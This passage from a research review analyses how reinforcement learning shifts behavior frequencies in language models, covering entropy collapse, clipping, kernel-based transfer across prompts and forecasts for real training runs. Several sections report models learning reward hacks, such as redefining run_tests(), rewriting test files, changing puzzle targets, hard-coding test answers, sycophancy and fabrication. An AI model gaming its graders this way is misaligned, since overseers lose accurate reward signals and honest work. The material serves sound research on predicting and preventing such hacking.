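The product u(a)·u(a′) measures how much an update that favors a also favors a′. If it is zero for every pair of different options, the formula reduces to one much like the vanilla theorem, with each option's advantage and log-probability weighted by its probability. Otherwise, an update that favors a rare word may also raise the probability of a common word with a similar meaning, and entropy could fall where the vanilla theorem predicts a rise.

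Even this version covers only how an update in one state affects entropy in that state. A real batch contains updates from thousands of other positions, all of which change the same weights, so a covariance calculated from separate logits is unlikely to predict every step accurately. The low correlations mean that it shouldn't replace measured entropy.

### Clipping and rounding also change entropy

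Settings unrelated to reward can greatly affect entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in runs with real rewards, removing the upper clipping bound raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller adjustments. When they raised the upper bound from 20% to 28% above the old probability, entropy at the end of training was 0.54 nats instead of 0.018, and average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was about one point lower.

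The number of gradient steps per batch also affects final entropy. With the standard bounds, entropy ended at 0.118 nats with one step per batch and 0.018 with four. Petrenko and colleagues explain that repeated steps on the same rollouts amplify the effect the advantages already have on entropy. Taking one step avoids this amplification, but entropy still falls if the starting model already assigns higher probability to better answers.

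They also traced part of the collapse to rounding. Many training programs store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format, before computing the ratio of new to old probability that clipping depends on. The rounding errors are positive about as often as negative. But the program computes the ratio by exponentiating the difference between the new and old log-probabilities, so a positive error raises the ratio more than an equal negative error lowers it. The computed ratio is therefore too high on average.

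As a result, tokens with rising probabilities reach the upper bound too early, and tokens with falling probabilities reach the lower bound too late. This pushes entropy down, the opposite of Clip-Higher's effect. The rounding is also coarser for rare tokens, because their log-probabilities are further from zero. Neighboring bfloat16 log-probabilities are about 0.016 apart near a probability of 2%, compared with 0.0005 near 90%.

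Computing the ratio in full precision removes the problem. Petrenko and colleagues report 79% on the standard test set of AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate simulated apps, using only their numerical corrections, and claim this was the best result at the time. They also found that a policy's final accuracy was more closely related to its entropy over the whole run than to its entropy at the end. This makes sense if entropy helps by letting the policy sample alternatives while it is still learning.

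These results make it risky to infer anything about a behavior's rewards from an entropy curve. Two runs with the same starting model, prompts and grader can have very different curves because they use different clipping bounds or number formats.

### The best checkpoint can be the worst start

Entropy can also be low before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often fine-tune a model on demonstrations, save several checkpoints and start reinforcement learning from the one with the highest score. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this practice on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 problems for up to 5.8 passes through the data and ran GRPO for 400 steps from each of five checkpoints. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds, using groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty.

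In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

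The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was the worst starting point in every seed. All five checkpoints had about a 90% to 93% chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, so the deeper checkpoints hadn't simply lost the ability to solve the problems.

Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to a lack of reward differences within groups. If a single attempt passes with probability p, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. When p is below 0.083, this exceeds one half, so most groups provide no reward signal. In one seed, pass@1 for the deepest checkpoint was 0.085 after 50 steps of GRPO and 0.020 after 200, at which point about 85% of groups would contain only failures.

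The threshold explains why the model couldn't recover, but not why the pass rate fell. All five checkpoints started above 0.083, and the deepest started furthest above it. Aphale and Liu attribute the fall to low entropy, which makes the rollouts in a group nearly identical. This explanation seems incomplete, because a model that repeats itself isn't necessarily wrong more often. Entropy also didn't predict every result. In one seed, the 3.8-epoch checkpoint had higher entropy than the 1.9- and 2.9-epoch checkpoints but did worse than both. They also measured entropy only at the first token after the prompt.

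The size of the effect depends on the evaluation. The peak scores come from 20 samples per problem on 40 problems, taken during training. In a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem, GRPO lowered pass@10 from 0.663 to 0.597 for the shallowest checkpoint and from 0.700 to 0.553 for the deepest. The deepest checkpoint still went from best to worst, but by a much smaller margin, and all five checkpoints scored lower after GRPO in this evaluation.

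The inversion didn't occur in a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its checkpoints had pass@1 between 0.351 and 0.413 before GRPO, at least four times the threshold, and their peak pass@10 stayed between 0.861 and 0.891. In the larger evaluation, the four checkpoints ranked in the same order before and after training. So longer fine-tuning isn't always harmful, and the danger seems greatest when a model has both low entropy and a modest pass rate. The two models differ in family, size and ability, so comparing them isn't enough to show which difference mattered.

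In the dispute about frequency, the Qwen result is a reason not to compare starting models by how often they succeed, because training worked worst from the checkpoint that most often wrote correct programs.

### From tokens to whole behaviors

Some evidence suggests that rare behaviors occur where a model is uncertain. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and compared its sentences with those of the starting model. They labeled a sentence as rare if its meaning, as represented by a separate language model, was far from anything in the starting model's responses. The rare sentences had higher average token entropy than the others. So did words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however," and sentences in which the model checked its own work. This correlation doesn't show that a behavior will become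 more common because it occurs where the model is uncertain.

The entropy of a whole response also contains very little information about the mix of behaviors. It equals the entropy of the choice between behaviors plus the average entropy of the responses within each behavior. At 0.37 nats per token, a 300-token response has an entropy of about 110 nats. The choice between C, R and O contributes 0.75 nats of this and could contribute at most 1.1. The rest is variation within behaviors, such as different wordings or orders of steps. Training could therefore remove most of a policy's entropy by settling on one way of writing each behavior, without changing any behavior's share.

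The token scores used by Clip-Cov have a related problem. Suppose the model commits to R with its first token, which has a probability of 2%, and each of the next 299 tokens has a probability of 99%. GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage, on average +0.449. If the batch's average log-probability is −0.37 and its average advantage is zero, the first token scores about −1.6 and the later tokens score about +0.16 each, or about +48 together. The response therefore appears to lower entropy, even though its first token, the only one that decides between behaviors, raises it.

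The mistake comes from pooling tokens from different positions. The theorem compares alternatives at the same position, and after the model has committed to R, those alternatives may all earn the same reward, in which case the correct covariance there would be zero. GRPO's shared advantage can't show this, because it credits the later tokens with a benefit that came from the first token.

Researchers can still apply the theorem to a behavior if they can find the point where the model commits to it. They would need the probability of each option at that point and an estimate of each option's average reward over many continuations. The reward covariance would then show which option should gain probability, and the covariance with log-probability would show whether the choice is becoming more or less varied. Average entropy over all tokens can only indicate that the policy is sampling fewer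 alternatives. To find out whether it has stopped producing a particular rare behavior, researchers have to count that behavior in the rollouts.

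## Do rewards on other prompts change the answer?

The growth laws so far assume that each prompt has its own parameters. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt also changes its answers to others. If a coding model earns reward on one task by editing the test file, it may become more likely to edit the test file on the next task, even if doing so earns no reward there.

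### Covariance between reward and a kernel

For each response, there is a direction of change in the weights that raises its probability fastest. How much an update on one response affects another depends on how closely their directions align. If the directions are similar, a step that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely. If they are perpendicular, the step doesn't change the other response's probability, and if they are opposite, the step makes the other response less likely.

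The *kernel* K measures this overlap. For response y to prompt x and response y′ to prompt x′, K is the dot product of ∇ log π(y | x) and ∇ log π(y′ | x′). Petrenko and colleagues used the same product for two tokens in a single state.

Under exact gradient ascent, the weights move along ∇J, which is the average over prompts of the covariance between reward and score. The log-probability of y changes at a rate equal to the dot product of that movement with ∇ log π(y | x). Taking the dot product inside the covariance gives

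d/dt log π(y | x) = (1/N) Σ Cov( r(x′, y′), K )

The sum runs over all N training prompts x′, and each covariance is over the policy's responses y′ to x′. A response to x therefore becomes more likely when, across the whole training set, the responses that earn above-average reward tend to be those whose updates also raise its probability. If every prompt had its own parameters, K would be zero between different prompts, and only the term for x would remain.

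Li and colleagues take this formula from two earlier works. In one of them, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), Ren and Sutherland studied how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. They suggest this could explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extended the analysis to reinforcement learning and split the kernel into two parts. One part comes from the model's last layer, which compares a *feature vector*, the network's internal summary of the text so far, with a stored vector for each possible next token. Through this layer, an update that raises a token's score in one context also raises it in every context with similar features. Tomihari found that the feature vectors of different samples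 had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means they point the same way. This part of an update therefore spreads widely, but it favors the same token whatever the question. The other part comes from the rest of the network, and its effect can depend more on what two contexts have in common.

Tomihari argues that the last-layer part makes models more confident because it reinforces tokens they already tend to sample. But confidence rises only if those common tokens also earn more reward than average. If every response earned the same positive reward, the updates would cancel on average, because the model samples rare tokens less often but makes larger updates when it does.

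### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li and colleagues tested how sharing a wrong answer across prompts affects reward hacking, using a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The prompts are the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9, and the model can answer with any of the 100 strings from "00" to "99". The grader accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer per prompt, so its error rate is always the same. They varied how many prompts share the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64.

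The model is a transformer with 101,706 parameters. Li and colleagues first trained it on a mixture of correct answers, random answers and a small share of accepted wrong answers, which left it 44.1% accurate. They then ran 400 steps of policy-gradient training with exact expectations and no KL penalty, using ten random seeds. Their main measure is the *hack share*, the fraction of a prompt's rewarded probability that goes to the accepted wrong answer, averaged over prompts. The hack share started at 0.128, and a pure filter would have kept it at that value.

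When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one prompt, the hack share fell to 0.025. When the same wrong answer worked on every prompt, it rose to 0.160, and final accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. The number of accepted errors was the same in both cases.

To check that shared weights caused the difference, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the same starting network and trained each copy on its prompt alone. With shared weights, the hack share rose by about 0.021 each time the number of prompts that accepted the wrong answer doubled, but with separate copies it did not measurably depend on that number. Even when every prompt accepted the same wrong answer, the separate copies' hack share fell by 0.090 over training, and their accuracy ended at 95.9%.

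The copies also show that most of the fall to 0.025 would have happened without sharing. The correct answer was usually the more common of the two rewarded answers at the start, and training within a prompt tends to favor the more common one. The effect of sharing is clearer in log-odds. Relative to the copies, sharing lowered the average log-odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by 1.00 (dividing the odds by about 2.7) when one prompt accepted the wrong answer, and raised them by 2.11 (multiplying the odds by about 8) when all prompts did.

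A universal wrong answer may spread because the gradients that favor it are partly aligned across prompts. At the start of reinforcement learning, the directions that favored it on two different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with only 0.03 for correct answers. The model could apparently produce one fixed wrong string in much the same way on every prompt, while each correct product needed its own weight changes.

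### Acceptance has to exceed the pass rate

Sharing can push a wrong answer down as well as up, because every prompt on which the grader rejects the answer gives it a negative advantage. Suppose the model gives the answer with the same probability on every prompt, and updates spread equally between all of them. Let V be the pass rate, meaning the average reward, and let u be the fraction of prompts on which the grader accepts the answer. The answer's advantage is 1 − V where the grader accepts it and −V where the grader rejects it, so its average advantage is

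u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

On average, the updates reinforce the wrong answer only while its acceptance rate exceeds the model's pass rate. If the grader accepts the wrong answer on 70% of prompts, its average advantage is +0.2 when the model passes half the time and −0.2 once the model passes 90% of the time. Training can therefore amplify a hack early in a run and suppress it later, even if the grader doesn't change.

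This condition doesn't include the grader's overall error rate. Li and colleagues varied the error rate and the number of prompts sharing a wrong answer, each over an eightfold range. The number of prompts accounted for 43% of the variation in the change in log-odds, and the error rate for 12%.

In general, u must be a weighted fraction. Each prompt's weight is the model's probability of giving the wrong answer there times the kernel between that prompt and the one of interest. In the main experiment, the initial training had made wrong answers more likely on prompts where the grader would accept them. A wrong answer that the grader accepted on only one prompt had a probability of about 3.3% there and 0.5% elsewhere. That prompt was only 1.6% of the prompts but had 9% of the answer's total probability.

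The main experiment therefore also changed two things at once, the grader and the starting model. To separate them, Li and colleagues used one fixed starting model per seed and varied only the prompts on which the grader accepted the shared wrong answer. The starting model gave that answer with similar probability on every prompt. Shared weights then suppressed the answer more than separate parameters did at every acceptance rate below 100%, including 50%. This fits the condition, because the pass rate eventually rose above every acceptance rate except 100%.

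The condition predicts effects on individual prompts only roughly. Li and colleagues used measured probabilities and kernels to calculate the effect of just the shared wrong answer and the correct answer. The result had the same sign as the exact effect of other prompts in 93% of averages over a condition and training step, but on only 70% of individual prompts. The calculation omitted influences about as large as those it included.

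### Step size, seeds and patches

The average hack share rose from 0.128 to 0.160 when every prompt accepted the wrong answer, but this is weak evidence of amplification. Nine of the ten seeds ended with hack shares between 0.02 and 0.22, and the tenth ended at 0.56. Without the tenth seed, the average would be about 0.11, below the starting value. Runs with other step sizes and other optimizers provide better evidence of amplification.

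| Training method and learning rate | Change in hack share, one prompt accepts | Change in hack share, all prompts accept |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO with groups of 8, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Plain gradient steps, 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

The main result used the smallest learning rate that came within 0.001 of the best reward. For Adam, that rate was usually 0.001. Tripling it turned a doubtful increase into a rise of 0.60 that appeared in all ten seeds. At a rate of 0.01, training amplified even the wrong answer that was accepted on only one prompt. The universal answer always did better than the single-prompt one, except at the largest learning rate for plain gradient steps, where training broke down and the hack share no longer depended clearly on how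 many prompts accepted the answer. The experiment is good evidence that sharing favors widely accepted hacks, but it doesn't show in general whether a given hack will end above or below its starting frequency.

A KL penalty removed the drift in both directions, which was not always an improvement. When each wrong answer worked on one prompt, a strong penalty kept the hack share at its starting value and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

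The most practical experiment compared two patches to the grader. Li and colleagues trained a model to produce both a universal wrong answer and a separate wrong answer for each prompt, and the grader accepted both. One patch made the grader reject the universal answer on all 64 prompts, and the other made it reject the 64 separate answers. Both patches fixed the same number of errors, so someone who only counted errors would rate them equally.

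At a learning rate of 0.003, the model trained with the universal patch finished 38 percentage points more accurate than the model trained with the other patch (95% interval 22 to 55 points), and it did better in nine of the ten seeds. At 0.001, the gap was 8 points. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt had a gap of 6 points, so sharing parameters across prompts clearly mattered at the larger learning rate but perhaps not at the smaller one. The grader's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the accuracy gap.

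### A tool the model never tried

In the multiplication task, a shared error is the same string each time. A habit can also spread as a general rule that leads to different actions in different situations. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw this in their puzzle game, where the model has to switch to another tool after its usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles during reinforcement learning, but its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points.

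This is consistent with the policy-gradient formula, in which a response the model never samples contributes nothing to the update. The update came from successful switches on other obstacles and affected this decision through shared weights. How often the model had tried the alternative at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Whether the run had learned to switch in general predicted this much better.

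Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also measured how much of the learning carried over to new problems. In runs that repeated each training problem eight times, the chance of a winning switch grew about sixfold on those problems in 100 steps and about 2.5-fold on new problems. The log-probability of a winning switch therefore rose about half as much on new problems as on the training problems.

The game's design made this kind of spread likely, because all 39 obstacles in the training data (the nine test obstacles and 30 others) follow the same pattern of a usual tool and an alternative. The researchers haven't looked inside the models to check that one shared habit is responsible. For the habit to spread, the starting model also needs some general version of it. In *Select and Improve*, the forward-only version apparently never found backward reasoning, since none of its successes used backward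 reasoning.

### Why diverse training might favor reward-seeking

When a habit helps on many kinds of task, training on each of them reinforces it, while a habit specific to one task is reinforced only by training on that task. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, uses this idea to analyze when a model will become a *reward-seeker*, which it loosely defines as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward in many training environments and acts accordingly. A model can also earn high reward without thinking about reward, by learning what works in each environment.

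The post divides rollouts into those with reward-seeking reasoning and those without it. Each kind's *skill* is its average reward in a given environment, so the difference between the two skills is a reward gap. Unlike the behaviors C and R, whose rewards are fixed, both kinds can improve with practice, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it earns more from the start and the other kind doesn't improve too quickly, or if it starts with no advantage but learns fast enough to gain one.

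The model then allows practice in one environment to affect others. Suppose a run has 100 environments, and each push on a general habit carries over to every other environment at one tenth of its strength. In each environment, the habit gets one full push plus 99 pushes of one tenth, or 10.9 times the push from that environment alone. A habit that doesn't transfer gets only the one full push. Under the vanilla growth law, a general habit with a reward gap of 1 and a starting share of 0.1% would need about 46 units of practice per environment to reach 50%, instead of the 506 it would need without transfer.

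For this reason, *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it starts out rare, but the rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes. The relationship between starting frequency and the number of environments needed is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The simulations assume that reward-seeking earns more on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skill. The post's model also assumes that improving at a task without reward-seeking doesn't improve performance on it with reward-seeking, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic". If general skills such as arithmetic or careful planning transfer just as well, diverse training may strengthen them and leave reward-seeking with no advantage.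 No experiment with a language model has tested the post's scaling law. The post suggests building small trained models in which researchers could measure the skill gaps and the amount of transfer.

### A weighted average of reward gaps

The kernel formula also applies to whole behaviors. On each prompt x′, write p′ for the behavior's share and gap′ for its reward gap, and suppose that the mean rewards with and without the behavior stay fixed. The average reward on that prompt then changes only through p′, and the behavior's log-odds on prompt x change at the rate

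(1/N) Σ k(x, x′) × p′(1 − p′) × gap′

Here k(x, x′) is the dot product of the two directions in the weights that raise the behavior's log-odds on x and on x′. With one prompt and two separate scores, k is 2 and the formula reduces to the vanilla growth law. With many prompts, an average of the reward gaps on all of them replaces the reward gap on x. The average weights each prompt x′ by k(x, x′), which measures how strongly it shares updates with x, and by p′(1 − p′), because training can't shift a behavior much on a prompt where the model almost never or almost always shows it.

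A behavior can therefore grow on a prompt where it lowers the reward, if it raises the reward on enough closely related prompts. It can also grow quickly on prompts where it is rare, if it is rewarded and more common on related ones. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 0.1% of its coding rollouts and 30% of its puzzle rollouts, with the same reward gap on both. The factor p′(1 − p′) is 0.001 for coding and 0.21 for puzzles. If updates carry over from puzzles to coding at one tenth of their strength, training on puzzles affects the shortcut on coding tasks about 20 times as strongly as training on coding does.

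*Select and Improve* shows how the balance can change during training. Forward reasoning helped on evaluation problems about three times as much as it hurt on inversion problems, and the model began by using it about half the time on both. By the formula, forward reasoning would decline on inversion problems from the start only if updates from evaluation problems carried over at less than about a third of full strength. If they carried over more strongly, it would grow there at first. But once the model reasoned forward on nearly all evaluation problems, p′(1 − p′) would be close to zero for them, and their influence would fade. Training on inversion problems could then lead the model to reason backward on them, if its weights could treat the two types differently. How strongly updates carried over at the start therefore can't be inferred from the model's final strategies.

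### How far the toy results carry

The kernel formula holds at each moment of exact gradient ascent in a model of any size. But forecasting a whole run requires knowing the kernel in advance, and the kernel can change as the weights change. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on others stayed roughly stable while they fine-tuned language models. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested a fixed kernel on 14 language tasks and found that it often described fine-tuning well when the training examples were written as natural prompts. It also extended the theory to Adam.

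*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that much of the earlier work assumed, without measuring, that fine-tuning stays close to this approximation. In its analysis, penalizing distance from the pretrained model can keep training close to the approximation. Many recent training runs for reasoning models drop even the KL penalty, so a kernel measured at the start of a run may be a poor guide to its later stages.

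Kernels also take a lot of computation for long responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of each response and still has to approximate the kernel to fit it in memory. For a reasoning model, the first token may be little help in predicting whether the model will later hack its tests.

The multiplication experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Its wrong answers are two digits long, and Li and colleagues trained the model to produce them. They suggest their result could explain why studies of reward hacking disagree. Zhang's false positives differ from one exercise to the next, while Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied a hack that edits the test file and works on every problem. The match is imperfect, because Zhang's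 false positives held steady, whereas in the toy model, training suppressed errors that worked on only one prompt. Li and colleagues propose testing the idea by calculating the weighted acceptance rate from Zhang's released rollouts.

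## Which measure better forecasts real training runs?

Several research groups have tried to use measurements of the starting model to predict how reinforcement learning will change a behavior. The best forecasts so far use both the behavior's frequency and the reward it earns. Experiments that change mainly one of the two suggest that both help because a lower frequency usually delays a behavior's growth, while a change in reward can make the behavior less common instead.

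### Forecasts for Beam

Two 2026 posts, one on Google's Gemini and one on the open model Olmo 3, reported that most of a model's safety-related behavior is in place before reinforcement learning begins. Reflection, the company that trained Beam, made the most direct attempt to answer this question. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, its researchers agree that the starting model is informative, but they found that a behavior's frequency could change dramatically during training.

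To forecast these changes, they scored a few dozen groups of rollouts before training and measured two things for each behavior. One was its frequency p. The other was g, its reward gap divided by the standard deviation of rewards within a group. They then used the equation

d/dt log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ 2c × g × p(1 − p)

where c is a learning constant that they fitted to one completed run and reused for the others. This is the vanilla growth law with the reward gap in standard deviations. Reflection calls it a "replicator-type equation," but the replicator equation has no factor p(1 − p). Since g × p(1 − p) is the behavior's reward covariance, also in standard deviations, the equation predicts that log-odds grow in proportion to covariance. A behavior grows if g is positive, shrinks if g is negative, and keeps its starting frequency if g is close to zero.

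Reflection used the same constant to forecast whether misbehaviors would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and relied on such forecasts to design filters and reward changes against template-heavy answers and unnecessary formatting. Its researchers report that the forecasts were accurate, but the evidence is mainly a figure comparing predicted and observed rates, and they give no overall success rate. Reflection is also reporting on its own model.

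The numerical results are for a different equation, which forecasts the average reward. Under the replicator equation, the average reward rises at a rate equal to its covariance with the advantage. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation σ, so this covariance is σ²/σ, and

d/dt (average reward) = c × σ

Training therefore raises the reward fastest where rollouts for the same prompt still earn different rewards.

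Across 318 runs, this equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in each component of the reward. The correlation was 0.46 for a simpler predictor, the pass@k ceiling, which is roughly the score the starting model would get if only the best of k attempts counted. Squaring these correlations shows that the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains and the ceiling for about 21%.

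This is good evidence that the spread of rewards before training helps predict improvement. It doesn't show that covariance predicts behaviors better than frequency does, because the ceiling measures the best the model can do, not how often it shows any behavior. The result doesn't confirm the behavior equation either, because the two equations make different predictions about rare successes. If the behavior is passing a pass/fail test, g is 1/σ. At a pass rate of 1%, the behavior equation predicts that the pass rate will rise only about one fiftieth as fast as the reward equation predicts.

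Neither equation includes the effect that training on some prompts has on behavior on others. Reflection trained Beam on some tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model began asking unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversations. The researchers had to add penalties in those conversations to reduce the unnecessary questions. Measuring g only on the ordinary conversations might not have predicted this effect.

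Reflection also changed a behavior's frequency on purpose. The model rarely admitted that it didn't know an answer, so before reinforcement learning the researchers made abstentions common enough to reinforce by fine-tuning it on examples of which about two thirds were abstentions. During reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Abstaining therefore gave a higher expected reward only on questions that the model would answer correctly less than half the time. Confident errors became rarer, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed about the same.

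### Rare words and common words

Jessica Li kept the reward rule the same and varied the base frequency in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a study by Prime Intellect, which provides tools for training models. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, wrote stories about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded stories containing one particular word that the prompt never mentioned.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Training steps until half the stories had it |
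|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Starting frequency correctly predicted the order in which the words took over. But "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories and still spreading when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no safe rarity threshold" and that rare hacks just take longer to spread.

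The times also allow a rough test of the growth laws. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" and took about four times as long to reach half the stories. The replicator equation predicts 2.3 times as long, and the vanilla growth law predicts about 20 times. Dividing by the true standard deviation gives about 5.7 times, which is closer. So rarity slowed growth in this experiment, but much less than the vanilla growth law predicts.

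The estimates for the rarest words are uncertain. All six percentages match counts out of 640 stories, and if that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A single appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The words also differed in how easily they fit the stories. A forest story can easily include a copper key, but rewarding "Tuesday" led the model to write different kinds of stories, and the share containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. Some of the delay for "Tuesday" may therefore come from how much else had to change.

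### The same starting model under different rewards

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) show how much the outcome can change when the starting frequency stays the same. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution, but the model can replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

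Before training, 0.09% of responses hacked the tests or tried to. After 200 steps of GRPO, the model hacked about 79% of the time on evaluation problems. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem correctly but still wrote its own test function. Hacking became the dominant behavior in every run without an intervention that Wong and colleagues observed, usually after 80 to 100 steps.

They then penalized every hack by the same amount as the reward for correctness, so that a hack earned no more than a wrong answer. Hacking stayed at about 0%. Both versions used the same starting model and prompts, so counting hacks in the starting model's responses would have given the same forecast for each.

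The researchers also tried leaving hacks out of the update without penalizing them. Hacking still rose slightly, to 0.9%. Responses that solved the problem and also replaced the tests still counted toward the update, and this behavior kept becoming more common.

In the unpenalized runs, a successful hack and a correct solution earned the same reward. If training had acted purely as a filter, correct solutions would have stayed far more common than hacks on problems the model could already solve fairly often. The hack probably took over because it worked on every problem, including those the model couldn't solve, and because the weights are shared, so reinforcing it on one problem made it more likely on others.

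This explanation also fits the effect of difficulty. If most honest attempts pass, a hack gains little over them, but if nearly all fail, it gains almost the full reward. A later paper by the same researchers, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), reports that including easier coding problems can reduce hacking. The paper also finds reward hacking in a medical chat task, where the model can gain reward through sycophancy, and in a biography task, where it can gain reward by making things up. Better monitors reduced hacking in these two tasks from 70–100%, depending on the seed, to 0%.

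Prime Intellect varied difficulty while holding the starting frequency fixed. The model wrote short texts that had to meet several visible requirements, and it also got a hidden bonus for using the word "silver." The prompts and the bonus stayed the same, and only the scoring of the visible requirements changed.

| Scoring of the visible requirements | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the texts had "silver" |
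|---|---|---|
| Must meet every requirement | Stays near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest counts | At the maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one is enough | At the maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden bonus took over fastest when the model couldn't earn the visible reward and slowest when it could improve that reward gradually. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the two rewards for a limited amount of training signal. Beam's equation gives a similar explanation if training divides by the standard deviation of the reward. The bonus is the same size in every run, but it equals fewer standard deviations when the visible reward also varies between rollouts. The results seem to come from one run per scoring rule, so the smaller differences may be noise.

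### Hacking before and after training in Countdown-Code

The evidence so far comes from one or two models at a time, but *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight on a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test. It can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the target to a number it can reach.

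When the researchers trained the eight models directly with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 example solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before applying reinforcement learning again. About 1.2% of these examples were hacks, which o4-mini had produced without being asked to.

After this fine-tuning, all the models still hacked almost 0% of the time. During reinforcement learning, hacking peaked between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, but stayed below 20% in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, and near zero in Llama 3.1 8B. The measured rates before reinforcement learning were therefore a poor guide to which models would end up hacking. The true rates might have been a better guide, because 0.01% and 1% both look like zero on a graph but differ a hundredfold.

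Khalifa and colleagues varied the frequency more systematically by fine-tuning three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, while keeping the reward the same. More hacking examples led to earlier hacking in all three models, but the effect on the final hacking rate varied by model. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% with any of the three sets. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at roughly 45% to 52% with the other two.

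The 19% is surprising because Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% with no fine-tuning. Perhaps the correct examples made the model better at the puzzle, which would have reduced the advantage of hacking. If so, fine-tuning changed the reward gap as well as the frequency, so the experiment didn't isolate frequency as cleanly as the fixed number of examples suggests.

The examples also seem to have influenced which hack the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose fine-tuning data included hacks, rewrote the test in nearly all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained only with GRPO, always changed the target instead. Both hacks earn full reward, and the frequency view predicts this pattern when rewards are equal. But these are different models, which might have learned different hacks anyway.

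Khalifa and colleagues also changed the reward for one starting model, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without a penalty, the model hacked 96.3% of the time in the final evaluation, when it always chose its most likely next token. Reducing the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 each brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning examples kept hacking near zero throughout training, even though the reward for hacking was still 1.

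Hacking also spread beyond the puzzle. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the share of test-passing solutions that used a hack rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models usually hard-coded the visible test answers in these exercises instead of rewriting the test, so a forecast for one specific hack could miss the broader tendency to hack.

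### Predicting when hacking takes over

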